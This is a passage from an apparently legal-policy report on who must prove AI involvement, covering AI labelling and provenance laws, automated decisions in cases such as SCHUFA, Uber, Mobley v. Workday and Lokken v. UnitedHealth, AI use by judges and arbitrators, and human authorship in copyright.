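This gives platforms a reason to label too much. A platform that labels a genuine photograph because a detector wrongly flagged it annoys one user, while a platform that ignores a correct flag may lose its immunity. The photographer declared that the picture was real, but in practice she now has to persuade the platform, which knows less than she does about how she took it.

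| Law | Who must mark or label | Who must check | Who must prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | AI providers; businesses and professionals who publish deepfakes or certain texts | Nobody, but providers must supply detectors | The regulator, though companies must explain their own measures |
| China | AI services, users and platforms | Platforms | The regulator |
| California | Large AI providers | Nobody, but providers must supply detectors; platforms must look for provenance data from 2027 | The state or local government that sues |
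| India | AI services and large platforms, relying partly on users' declarations | Large platforms | The party suing or prosecuting, though a platform claiming immunity would normally have to show that it took due care |

### "No label, therefore human-made"

As more AI companies mark their output, people will be tempted to treat unmarked content as genuine. Suppose people post 1,000 videos during an election campaign and 200 are AI-made, all by systems that mark their output. The people posting leave the mark on 180 of these and remove it from the other 20 to deceive voters. Only 20 of the 820 unmarked videos (2.4%) are then AI-made, so a viewer who assumes that an unmarked video is genuine will nearly always be right.

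The assumption fails for every video made to deceive. It also becomes much less reliable once a dispute begins. If candidates challenge 40 of the unmarked videos, including all 20 fakes, half of the challenged videos are fake. A court that relied on the 2.4% figure would be judging disputed cases by a general rate, which is the mistake Cleary warned about.

Pennycook and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. AI labels may likewise make unlabelled fakes more convincing if viewers think somebody has checked everything.

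### "No provenance record, therefore suspect"

The opposite inference, that a photograph without a signed record of its origin is probably fake, can be weak. Suppose residents of a flooded town take 1,000 genuine photographs, 100 of them with cameras that sign their files. Messaging apps strip the records from 60 of those, leaving 40 photographs with a record and 960 without. Even if no fake had a record, a fake would be only 1.04 times as likely as a genuine photograph to lack one. A missing record would raise a 50% probability that a photograph is fake to 51%.

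If 900 of the 1,000 genuine photographs kept their records, a missing record would be ten times as likely for a fake, and would raise the same suspicion to 91%. California's rules for platforms and cameras may eventually bring this closer. The 100 honest people without records would then be worse off than today, and some would have good reasons for lacking them. A protester, for example, may turn off her phone's signing function because she fears the police could trace the picture to her.

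A mark showing AI involvement can also mislead, because someone can discredit a genuine recording by retouching it with a tool that adds the mark. For example, a mayor filmed taking a bribe could use such a tool to brighten the sky in the video. It would then help viewers to know that the AI changed only the sky, but the European code only encourages companies to record what their systems altered.

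WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected to this when it appeared in a draft of the code. It wanted companies to record the tools and operations used on a file and to protect information that could identify people. That would make the mayor's trick much easier to detect without exposing the person who filmed him.

### Deepfakes that a disclosure makes lawful

Some election laws allow deepfakes that carry a disclosure. The New Hampshire General Court's *Synthetic Media and Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes*, the election law described earlier, exempts an item from its ban if the item states that AI manipulated or generated it and that it "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". In a video, the statement must stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as any other text. In audio, a speaker must read it at the beginning and end, and at least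 every two minutes in longer recordings.

A campaign that includes an AI disclosure has admitted AI involvement, so nobody needs to prove it. If there is no disclosure, a candidate who sues still has to prove that the item is an AI deepfake and that the distributor knew or should have known this. The candidate should bear this burden because a genuine video of a candidate insulting voters would not have a disclosure either. If the law presumed AI involvement whenever a disclosure was missing, a cautious publisher might drop the genuine video or falsely label it as fake.

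The law does not stop anyone from adding the statement to a genuine video. The candidate's supporters could repost the insult with a notice that it never happened, and the ban would not apply because the video is not a deepfake.

Mandatory disclosure may also burden speech when nobody disputes that AI was used. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked a California election law with a similar size rule, partly because the notice would have filled the screen in the parody video at issue. New Hampshire exempts satire and parody, but a court may then have to decide whether a video is satire.

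### Branum's argument about the default

In the United States, the burden of proving AI involvement may also affect constitutional rights. Some legal scholars argue that language model output is not speech under the First Amendment, which would make it easier to regulate. Branum (2026), who works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, replies in *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?* that someone would then have to separate human speech from machine output. She argues that such a rule needs a standard for attributing words to a person, and a default for cases where nobody can tell whether a person wrote them.

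She imagines a state that requires a label on machine-generated election advocacy unless a person wrote it or adopted it by knowingly putting it forward as their own. A campaign volunteer tells an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later the agent is still writing and posting messages that no person has selected or approved. If the original instruction counts as adoption, a compulsory label burdens the volunteer's speech. Otherwise, the constitutional objection to the label is weaker.

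A detector or provenance record may indicate that AI was used, but no available tool shows whether a person adopted a particular post as their own speech. In ambiguous cases, legal protection therefore depends on whether the government must prove that the post is machine output or the speaker must prove that they adopted it.

The second default would force some speakers to identify themselves. An anonymous critic of a local employer could hardly prove that she wrote a post without revealing who she is. Branum also expects institutions to ask whether a real person controls the account instead of who wrote the text, because that question is easier to answer. Technology companies and researchers have proposed digital credentials that could prove this without giving each website the person's name. The person would first have to prove to an issuer that they are real, for example with identity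 documents or a biometric scan.

Such a credential does not prove authorship, because a verified person can post chatbot-written text and an automated account can post text written by a person. It also creates new risks. Branum notes that a 2025 breach may have exposed about 70,000 images of identity documents that users of the chat service Discord had submitted for age-related appeals. Many Americans have no current photo identification at all.

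Courts might not stop a state from requiring identity checks on speakers. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court protected anonymous campaign leaflets. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld age checks on websites with sexual material, treating the burden on adults as incidental to keeping the material from minors. Branum fears that if machine output has no protection, a state could defend identity checks on every speaker in the same way.

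### Replies to Branum

Branum's argument is strong against laws that depend on human authorship, but much weaker against a duty on AI companies to mark their output. She accepts that a law regulating a known chatbot provider does not have to identify an unknown speaker. A provider can add the mark automatically, whoever the user is and whether or not the user adopts the words. The mark also helps people who will never take part in a hearing, such as a pensioner deciding whether to believe a video of a politician.

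Marks need not identify the user either. California prohibits detection tools from revealing personal provenance data, and the European code advises companies to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata. But California's hidden disclosure includes a unique identifier, and if the company keeps records linking that identifier to an account, a court could order it to reveal the user.

The volunteer's agent is not a very convincing example of uncertain proof, because everyone in Branum's story knows what happened. The open question is whether a general instruction given weeks earlier counts as adoption, and no burden of proof can answer that. The legislature has to define adoption, just as a university has to define how much AI use it allows. The default matters when nobody knows whether there was a volunteer, what he asked for, or whether he approved the post.

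For those cases, a legislature could choose the first default and require the government to prove that a post is machine output. As Branum acknowledges, an agency investigating one case can obtain account records and testimony that a platform sorting millions of posts cannot. Some automated propaganda would escape enforcement, but anonymous speakers would not have to identify themselves. The Supreme Court's decision in *Speiser* also supports this choice, because it struck down a procedure that made people prove their speech was lawful.

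Part of what Branum fears is already happening under European rules. AI-generated text about public matters needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance, including its accuracy, and someone takes editorial responsibility. The publisher has to show this, and the guidelines advise publishing the name and contact details of the responsible person or office. A freelance blogger who uses AI and writes under a pseudonym may therefore have to either label carefully checked work as AI-made or give readers a way to trace him.

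The guidelines also state that AI agents dealing directly with people should disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If the volunteer's agent argued with European voters online, telling them that it was automated would prevent most of the deception. Naming the volunteer would add accountability but take away the anonymity he would have had if he had written the messages himself.

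## Proving that a machine made a decision

Someone refused a job, a loan, a benefit or a visa sees only the refusal, which does not show whether software made the decision. If she suspects that it did, the organisation can answer that an employee decided, and it holds nearly all the evidence. Whether software made the decision may not matter in a complaint about unequal outcomes, like the one in *Danfoss*, but some rights exist only if a machine decided.

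### Europe's "solely automated" test

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises, but a company relying on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

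The word "solely" makes these rights hard to use. To show that nobody was meaningfully involved in a decision, an applicant needs to know how the organisation reached it, but she can demand that information only if nobody was meaningfully involved.

The *SCHUFA* ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023 made it easier to prove that a decision was automated. A German bank refused a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

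After *SCHUFA*, a loan applicant can still argue that a machine made the decision even if an employee signed the refusal. The applicant can do this by showing that the bank nearly always follows the score, but a single refusal isn't enough to show that. In *SCHUFA*, the national court had already found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Other applicants would need the lender's figures.

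In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used her data to reach the result. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

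### What Uber and Ola had to show

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber argued that software looked for possible fraud but a specialised team investigated before anyone lost an account. The first court accepted this in 2021.

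The appeal court did not accept Uber's account. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but it did not show that their work was much more than symbolic, according to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which staff contacted a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to close the account. The drivers did not have to prove what happened in Kraków, which they could not have done.

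This allocation fits the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. If Uber's account was true, it could also have met the burden easily by counting the cases in which its team cleared a driver, since a team that really investigates will sometimes do so.

The rulings covered much more than dismissals. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists ride allocation, pricing, driver ratings and fraud scores among the decisions that met the test. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the three rulings, explains that Uber and Ola had to disclose, in general terms, the factors they considered and their relative weight. The court let the companies protect some trade secrets but not withhold everything.

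Metikoš criticises the court for limiting Article 15(1)(h) to solely automated decisions. An algorithm may be crucial even when a person makes the final choice, and in 2020 the Austrian data protection authority granted a request without finding that the decision was fully automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act later filled part of this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person signed them. However, legislators have postponed the main rules for those systems.

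The drivers did not get their information immediately after winning. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). A foundation has since claimed in a Dutch collective action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, that Uber's automated setting of drivers' pay and allocation of rides breaks the ban in Article 22.

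The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. The platform must give written reasons, and its reviewers must have the competence and authority to override the software. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. A driver who loses an account can now ask who made the decision without first proving that it was automated.

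### Notices that must mention the algorithm

French law requires a public authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm to say so in the notice and explain how to request the algorithm's rules. On request, the authority must also disclose the algorithm's parameters and their weighting. It must also disclose how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which applicants elsewhere struggle to prove.

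Since July 2020, a solely automated decision has been void if its notice leaves out the required statement that an algorithm was used. This penalty does not apply to decisions in which software only assisted an official. If a housing-benefit refusal lacked the statement, the authority could therefore reply that an official had made the decision, and the claimant would again have to prove that it was solely automated. Without that proof, the omission would still be unlawful, but the refusal would not automatically be void.

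When France's Constitutional Council approved the rule in 2018, it barred authorities from relying solely on an algorithm whose principles they cannot disclose or that can revise its own rules without their control. For example, a benefits office could not defend an unexplained refusal by saying that its supplier's model was confidential.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose any use of automated tools when they give reasons for restricting content. All but the smallest platforms also send these statements of reasons to a public database, where they classify each decision as fully automated, partly automated or not automated. A false entry would itself be a breach. But "partly automated" covers both a moderator who considered a post for ten minutes and one who accepted the software's suggestion with one click.

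Platforms do not always give these reasons. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against X, formerly Twitter, for restricting the visibility of a Dutch user, Danny Mekić, without adequately explaining why. He had to discover the restriction himself, because a user whose posts silently disappear from search results receives no notice to contest.

### Rejections in the middle of the night

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, so the question of who made a decision usually arises as part of another claim. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the recruitment software company Workday and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination.

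Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that rejection emails sent at such hours made it plausible that the decisions were automated. At that stage, Mobley had to show only that his claim was plausible, not that it was probable. The emails did not prove automation, but they helped him get far enough in the case to demand evidence.

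A rejection within an hour in the middle of the night is good evidence of automation, but a recruiter working in India could also have sent it. An overnight rejection of an application sent days earlier is weaker evidence, because an email program may hold a recruiter's afternoon decisions until night. Automation also doesn't imply AI, since a simple rule that rejects everyone without a driving licence works just as quickly. Judge Lin made a similar distinction when she wrote that the maker of a spreadsheet is not responsible if an employer uses it to filter out applicants over 40. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

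In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim against Workday proceed provisionally as a collective action, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday had told the court that its system processed about 1.1 billion rejections in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. Each member of the collective must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them.

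Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November in which Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features processed most of the applicants, and that employers' recruiters decide whom to reject. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

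That comparison makes it very hard to prove automation from a single rejection. If the outcomes look alike with and without the AI, a rejection has a likelihood ratio of about one, so it is almost no evidence that AI was involved. Only about 18% of those employers had switched a feature on, so without better evidence any given rejection probably came from an employer that had not.

People who applied widely are in a stronger position. If someone applied to ten of these employers chosen at random, there is an 87% chance that at least one had a disputed feature switched on, and several named plaintiffs say they applied for hundreds of jobs. But only an employer's records could show whether it used the feature for a particular vacancy.

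The plaintiffs have had trouble getting those records. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain it from them on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of the customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The judge also held that attorney–client privilege protected Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday's argument that there is "no evidence" may therefore reflect who holds the data more than how employers used the software.

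The case is still at a preliminary stage. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Judge Lin refused Workday an early appeal in July 2026. The judge will hear argument on the group claims on 9 March 2027.

### An insurer that promised doctors

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the question of whether a machine made the decision arises from a contract. UnitedHealth sells private plans under Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, and its plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would decide on claims. Patients allege that the company instead used nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital, to end payment for their nursing care.

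Because of the promise, the patients do not have to prove that nH Predict was biased, only that it made a decision the contract reserved for people. They still bear the burden of proving that, although UnitedHealth made the promise and employs the doctors.

In September 2025, the court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of disclosure to whether the program had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The refusal matters because a pattern across thousands of claims is harder to explain away than a handful of files, which may look ordinary because each has a doctor's name on it.

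The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then set out what the company had to disclose. The list includes:

- its policies for these claims since January 2017, two and a half years before it says it began using nH Predict
- documents on the program's design goals, including whether its makers meant it to replace doctors' judgement
- performance reviews and disciplinary records of the staff who recommend how much care to cover
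- the internal AI review board's documents on the program.

UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the source code, data or rules. That limit is sensible in this dispute, since the code would show how nH Predict estimates a length of stay but not whether a doctor felt free to disagree. The staff reviews are more revealing, because the patients allege that managers expected employees to keep stays within 1% of the program's prediction and disciplined those who departed from it.

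The order also cites a Senate report's finding that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using the program. The report gives rates of 10.9% for 2020 and 22.7% for 2022, both after the program's introduction in July 2019. These figures cannot show what changed when the program was introduced, so the older documents may matter more.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made any of the decisions. In May 2026 the judge reset the timetable for disclosure and class certification. The latest dispute is over damages. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, the patients oppose UnitedHealth's attempt to add the filed-rate doctrine as a defence more than a year after the deadline. The doctrine stops courts from questioning prices filed with a regulator.

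### Visa software and suspected facial recognition

Canadian immigration officers use a program called Chinook to process applications in bulk. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that the software had made the decision. The Federal Court found that an officer had made it, with input "assembled by artificial intelligence", although the immigration department maintains that Chinook does not use AI. The judge held that the validity of the refusal depended on whether it was reasonable, regardless of who or what had helped prepare it, and wrote that any other approach would "elevate process over substance".

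This approach makes AI involvement irrelevant, so nobody has to prove it. It works if the reasons are detailed enough to test, but visa refusals often contain only a few standard sentences. Chinook can generate standard wording for officers to use, and reasons supplied by software are poor evidence that the officer thought about the application.

*Barre v. Canada* (2022) reached the opposite result. Two women had refugee status as Somalis, and the government wanted to remove it because their photographs resembled those of two Kenyans who had entered Canada on study permits. The women suspected that officials had found the match with Clearview AI's facial recognition software. The minister refused to disclose the method, citing an exception in privacy law for investigations. The refugee tribunal accepted the refusal, reasoning that a border agency would not have used a product no longer allowed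 in Canada.

The Federal Court set the decision aside. It found that the tribunal had accepted the minister's refusal too readily and had no proper basis for its assumption about Clearview. The women did not have to prove that officials had used facial recognition, because the government was relying on the match and had to let them test it. In *Haghshenas* the software only organised the file, whereas in *Barre* it may have supplied the main evidence.

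Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making offers a partial remedy in other cases. It requires departments to give notice when they use a system to support or replace an official's decision.

### Judges and arbitrators

Public officials have an advantage that a private company such as Uber lacks. American courts presume that officials have properly carried out their duties unless there is clear evidence to the contrary, a rule known as the presumption of regularity. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that litigants should not question an official about how he reached a decision, just as they cannot question a judge. It later allowed such questioning after a strong showing of bad faith. Canadian courts similarly presume that a visa officer considered all the evidence.

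A person who claims that software wrote an official decision therefore needs strong evidence and usually cannot question the best witness, the decision-maker. There is good reason for this, since otherwise every losing party could demand to question the judge. But the presumption developed when pages of reasons normally took somebody hours to write, and a chatbot can now produce them in a minute.

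In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, LaPaglia, who had lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve, asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, alleging that the arbitrator had used AI to decide the case. The arbitrator issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays, according to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*. The award also contained uncited facts that nobody had put in evidence, such as a remark about horror games on Roblox. LaPaglia's lawyers offered ChatGPT's assessment that the passage was probably AI-generated.

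None of this evidence is strong. Chatbots are unreliable detectors, and arbitrators could add outside facts long before AI existed. LaPaglia's petition said that Roblox has no horror elements, but users have built many popular horror games on it, so the supposed hallucination was true. Valve pointed out that the petition itself misattributed a quotation to an 1853 case. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), the law professor Eugene Volokh traced the quotation to an annotation reproduced on an AI legal platform's website.

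The judge dismissed LaPaglia's case in December 2025 because too little money was at stake for a federal court to hear it, so nobody has ruled on whether the arbitrator used AI or whether it would matter. Even with proof, LaPaglia might have lost. American courts can cancel awards only on narrow grounds, such as when an arbitrator commits misconduct or exceeds their powers. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton said he doubts one hallucinated citation would be enough. In January 2026 California's Senate passed a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Unless arbitrators had to keep drafts or disclose their tools, a party would still have to prove the delegation.

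Errors have exposed courts' use of AI more effectively than litigants' suspicions have. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers found invented quotations and other serious mistakes. Wingate at first called the mistakes in his ruling clerical and declined to explain further. The cause came out only in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to both judges. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used the AI service Perplexity.

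Nobody had to prove AI involvement to show that the rulings were wrong, as with fabricated citations in lawyers' briefs. If AI had drafted a ruling without obvious errors, the ruling would have survived, and the losing party would never have known that AI was involved.

Sometimes the organisation is the one claiming that a machine was responsible. In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a letter that appeared to waive the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. The tax office replied that the letter came from a template and that no official had decided to waive the interest. The court agreed, and the taxpayer lost. Unless an agency has to prove how a decision was made, it can say that a refusal was a human decision and that a favourable letter was automatic, and get the benefit of the doubt both times.

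### Evidence that a person really decided

European data protection guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the result and whose review is more than a token gesture. A job description may show authority, and training records may show competence. It is much harder to establish whether the reviewer actually thought about a particular case. Asking her rarely helps, because someone who handled 20,000 files last year will not remember any one of them, even if she read it carefully.

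Review times can disprove a claim of human review but seldom prove it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials over two months, which is too little time to read a medical file. A ten-minute review is less conclusive, because the system may record only that the file was open. Short reviews can also be genuine, for instance when a compulsory form is missing.

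An override rate is the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers reject. A company that can show a substantial override rate has good evidence that its reviewers use their own judgement. A rate near zero is ambiguous, because the reviewers may be following the software blindly or the software may almost always be right.

Whether an unbroken run of confirmations suggests that the software made the decisions depends on how many errors there were to catch. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 400 refusals in a row. If the software wrongly recommends refusal in 5% of cases and a careful reviewer would catch half of those errors, the chance that careful reviewers would override none of the refusals is about one in 25,000. If the software is wrong in only 0.2% of cases, the chance is 67%. A court therefore needs to know the software's error rate as well as the reviewers' override rate,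 and an applicant is unlikely to have either figure.

An organisation can test its reviewers by adding fictitious files with deliberately wrong machine recommendations to their caseload. Reviewers who reverse 30 out of 50 of these recommendations are plainly reading the files, while reviewers who reverse none are not. The test only shows how reviewers behave in general, but that is more than a court can usually learn about one decision.

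Logs are most useful when they show the order of events. If a reviewer recorded her own view before seeing the score, she could not have copied it. If she saw the score first, the log can't show whether she agreed for good reasons or out of habit. Contact with the person affected is better evidence. If Uber's staff had telephoned the drivers, asked about the suspicious trips and noted the answers, the court could have examined those notes.

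A reviewer also has little practical authority to disagree with the software if she has to write a page to reject its recommendation but can accept it with a click, or if she receives a poor appraisal for rejecting it too often. The staff records in *Lokken* may therefore be more useful evidence than the individual patients' files.

### When the organisation says nothing

An applicant who asks who made the decision may get no answer, or may be told only that "our team reviewed your application". Courts and legislators have three main ways to respond.

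| Remedy | What triggers it | What the person gains | Who may lose unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse inference | The organisation withholds or destroys records it should have | An extra piece of evidence | The applicant, if the organisation never kept records |
| Nullity | The organisation omits a required notice | The decision has no effect | An organisation that made a sound decision but sent a defective notice |
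| Reversed burden | A law, or a first showing by the applicant | The organisation must prove that a person decided | An organisation whose staff decided but kept no record |

**Adverse inference** is the mildest. The judge may treat silence as a sign that the records would be unhelpful, but must weigh it with the other evidence. If half of the organisations that let software decide ignore questions about how a decision was made, and a fifth of those that use people do, silence has a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Silence would then raise a 30% probability of automation to 52%, just enough to meet the preponderance standard, but a 20% probability only to 38%.

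American federal courts restrict the inference further. A judge can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them. The presumption therefore doesn't apply to a company that never recorded how its staff used a score. Employment law is stricter because employers have to keep records of how their selection methods affect different groups. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns that a gap in those records may allow an agency or plaintiff to infer a discriminatory effect. That inference does not extend to whether software caused the effect.

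**Nullity** punishes a missing notice but does not help anyone find out what happened, and its value depends on what the decision took away. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court annulled Uber's automated dismissals and ordered the company to reinstate the drivers, in a 2021 default judgment after Uber did not appear. Annulment gave those drivers back their accounts. Someone refused a visa gains much less from annulment, because she still has no visa and must wait for a second decision, which the same software may help to make.

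Legislators could make every decision void if it omits a statement of how the organisation made it, whether or not a machine was involved. That would remove the weakness in the French rule, since the claimant would only have to produce the decision letter. But it would also void careful human decisions over a clerical omission, which might harm people who had relied on them, such as the candidate who got the job.

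A **reversed burden** deals directly with the uncertainty, and it worked in the Uber appeal. A large company can meet it with logs, override figures and the name of the reviewer. Unlike adverse inference, it also covers a company that kept no records, because the lack of proof counts against the company. But proving that a machine made the decision helps the applicant only if the law attaches a consequence to it. Under the GDPR she can demand an explanation and a human review, whereas in *Haghshenas* the same proof would have changed nothing.

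Reversing the burden of proof is harder to justify against a small organisation. A landlord who reads five applications and picks one has no record of how she decided. Requiring the applicant to first present some evidence of AI involvement would protect her. The signs in *Mobley* suggest that this evidence could include a refusal within the hour at night, an advertised screening feature, or identical outcomes across many applications. The landlord's refusal would have none of these, so she would not have to prove anything.

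## Proving human authorship in copyright and patent law

American copyright and patent law protect only what a person created, so a defendant accused of copying a drawing or an invention may avoid liability by showing that AI created the original. The illustrator or company suing therefore has reason to worry about proof of AI involvement, while a rejected applicant may want to prove that a machine made the decision.

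### Registering a copyright in the United States

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested the human authorship rule with a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. His application stated that his software had made the picture autonomously, and the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it in 2019. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The case settled that an author must be human, but the courts did not have to decide how to prove human authorship, because Thaler's own application attributed the picture to a machine.

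Most applicants who use AI do part of the work themselves. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2023 guidance tells them to describe what a person contributed, and to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim. The Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) adds that prompts alone do not currently give a person enough control over the result to be its author. An artist can still hold copyright in her creative changes to AI output, her arrangement of it, or her own drawing if it remains visible in the output.

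The Copyright Office receives about half a million applications a year and must rely mostly on what applicants tell it. It registered all of Kristina Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* because her application did not mention that an image generator, Midjourney, had made the pictures. After finding out, the Office limited the registration to her text and her arrangement of the words and images (Ladhani, 2026, *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*).

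The Copyright Office refused to register a prize-winning picture that Jason Allen had made with over 600 Midjourney prompts and then edited in Photoshop, because he would not exclude the parts that Midjourney had generated. His Photoshop edits might have qualified for protection, but the Office had too little evidence of what he had changed to decide. An applicant therefore has to prove the extent of the human contribution as well as its existence.

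Allen sued, comparing his use of Midjourney to using a camera. In January 2026 the Office asked the Colorado court to uphold its refusal, arguing that he was claiming expression that Midjourney had created, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The court had not ruled by June 2026. Its decision may give little guidance on proof, because the two sides mostly agree on what Allen did but disagree about whether it made him an author.

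Kent Keirsey, who runs an AI image company, had better records and obtained a copyright registration. The U.S. Copyright Office first refused to register his picture *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, which he had built by repeatedly regenerating selected areas of an AI image. It reversed its decision in January 2025 after he explained the process and supplied a time-lapse video of it. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the AI-made elements.

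### What the certificate proves

Under section 410(c) of the Copyright Act, a registration certificate is prima facie evidence that the copyright is valid and that the facts stated in the certificate are true, provided the owner registered the work before publication or within five years after it. National Law Review's *Who Owns AI-Generated Content?* (2026) lists evidence a defendant could use to rebut this presumption: the artist's public statements, metadata, source files, version histories and prompt logs.

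Congress explained in 1976 that an owner should not have to prove every fact behind a copyright unless the defendant effectively challenges it. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit accordingly requires the defendant only to offer some evidence against validity. This is close to Thayer's "bursting bubble" theory of presumptions, under which the owner loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Other courts say the defendant must prove invalidity, so the outcome of an evenly balanced case may depend on where the owner sues.

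A copyright registration certificate is weak evidence of whether AI was involved, because the Copyright Office has normally repeated what the applicant wrote. The presumption of validity is therefore reliable only if applicants are honest, so the penalty for a false application is important.

Under Section 411(b), a court can disregard a certificate that contains an error only if the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Copyright Office would likely have refused registration had it known the truth. The court must ask the Office about the second condition. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an honest mistake about the law excuses the applicant, just as a mistake about the facts does. An artist who sincerely thought she did not need to disclose an AI-made background can therefore keep her registration, although a judge may doubt the sincerity of an experienced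 applicant.

An applicant who knowingly hid the AI-made parts can lose the right to sue on that registration. She can register again accurately, but she generally cannot then claim statutory damages or legal fees for copying that began earlier. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work for wilful copying, while her provable losses may be a few hundred dollars, so losing statutory damages can end the case in practice. Knowingly making a false statement of a material fact in the application is also a crime, with a fine of up to $2,500.

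Ladhani worries that uncertainty about how much human work is enough will tempt creators to conceal AI use. In the panel discussion *My Own Three Hands* (Gates, Backman and colleagues), the legal scholar and musician Zachary Cooper went further, calling the distinction between human and machine work unworkable. He said the authorities can either "track them or trust them", and that a musician who finds 100 old songs on a hard drive cannot remember which buttons he pressed for each. The lawyer Dori Hanswirth replied that the Office cares about generative platforms, not every digital tool.

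Cooper is right that many honest creators will be unable to give an accurate account. The *Unicolors* rule protects them from the penalty for lying, but they still need evidence if a defendant rebuts the presumption.

### The Chinese image cases

Chinese courts have protected some AI-generated images, so a claimant there may have to prove what she did with the AI. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court found that a man was the author of a portrait he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. He could show his prompts, his settings and how he had adjusted them, and the court treated these choices as his intellectual contribution. A blogger who had used the picture without permission had to pay him 500 yuan, about $70.

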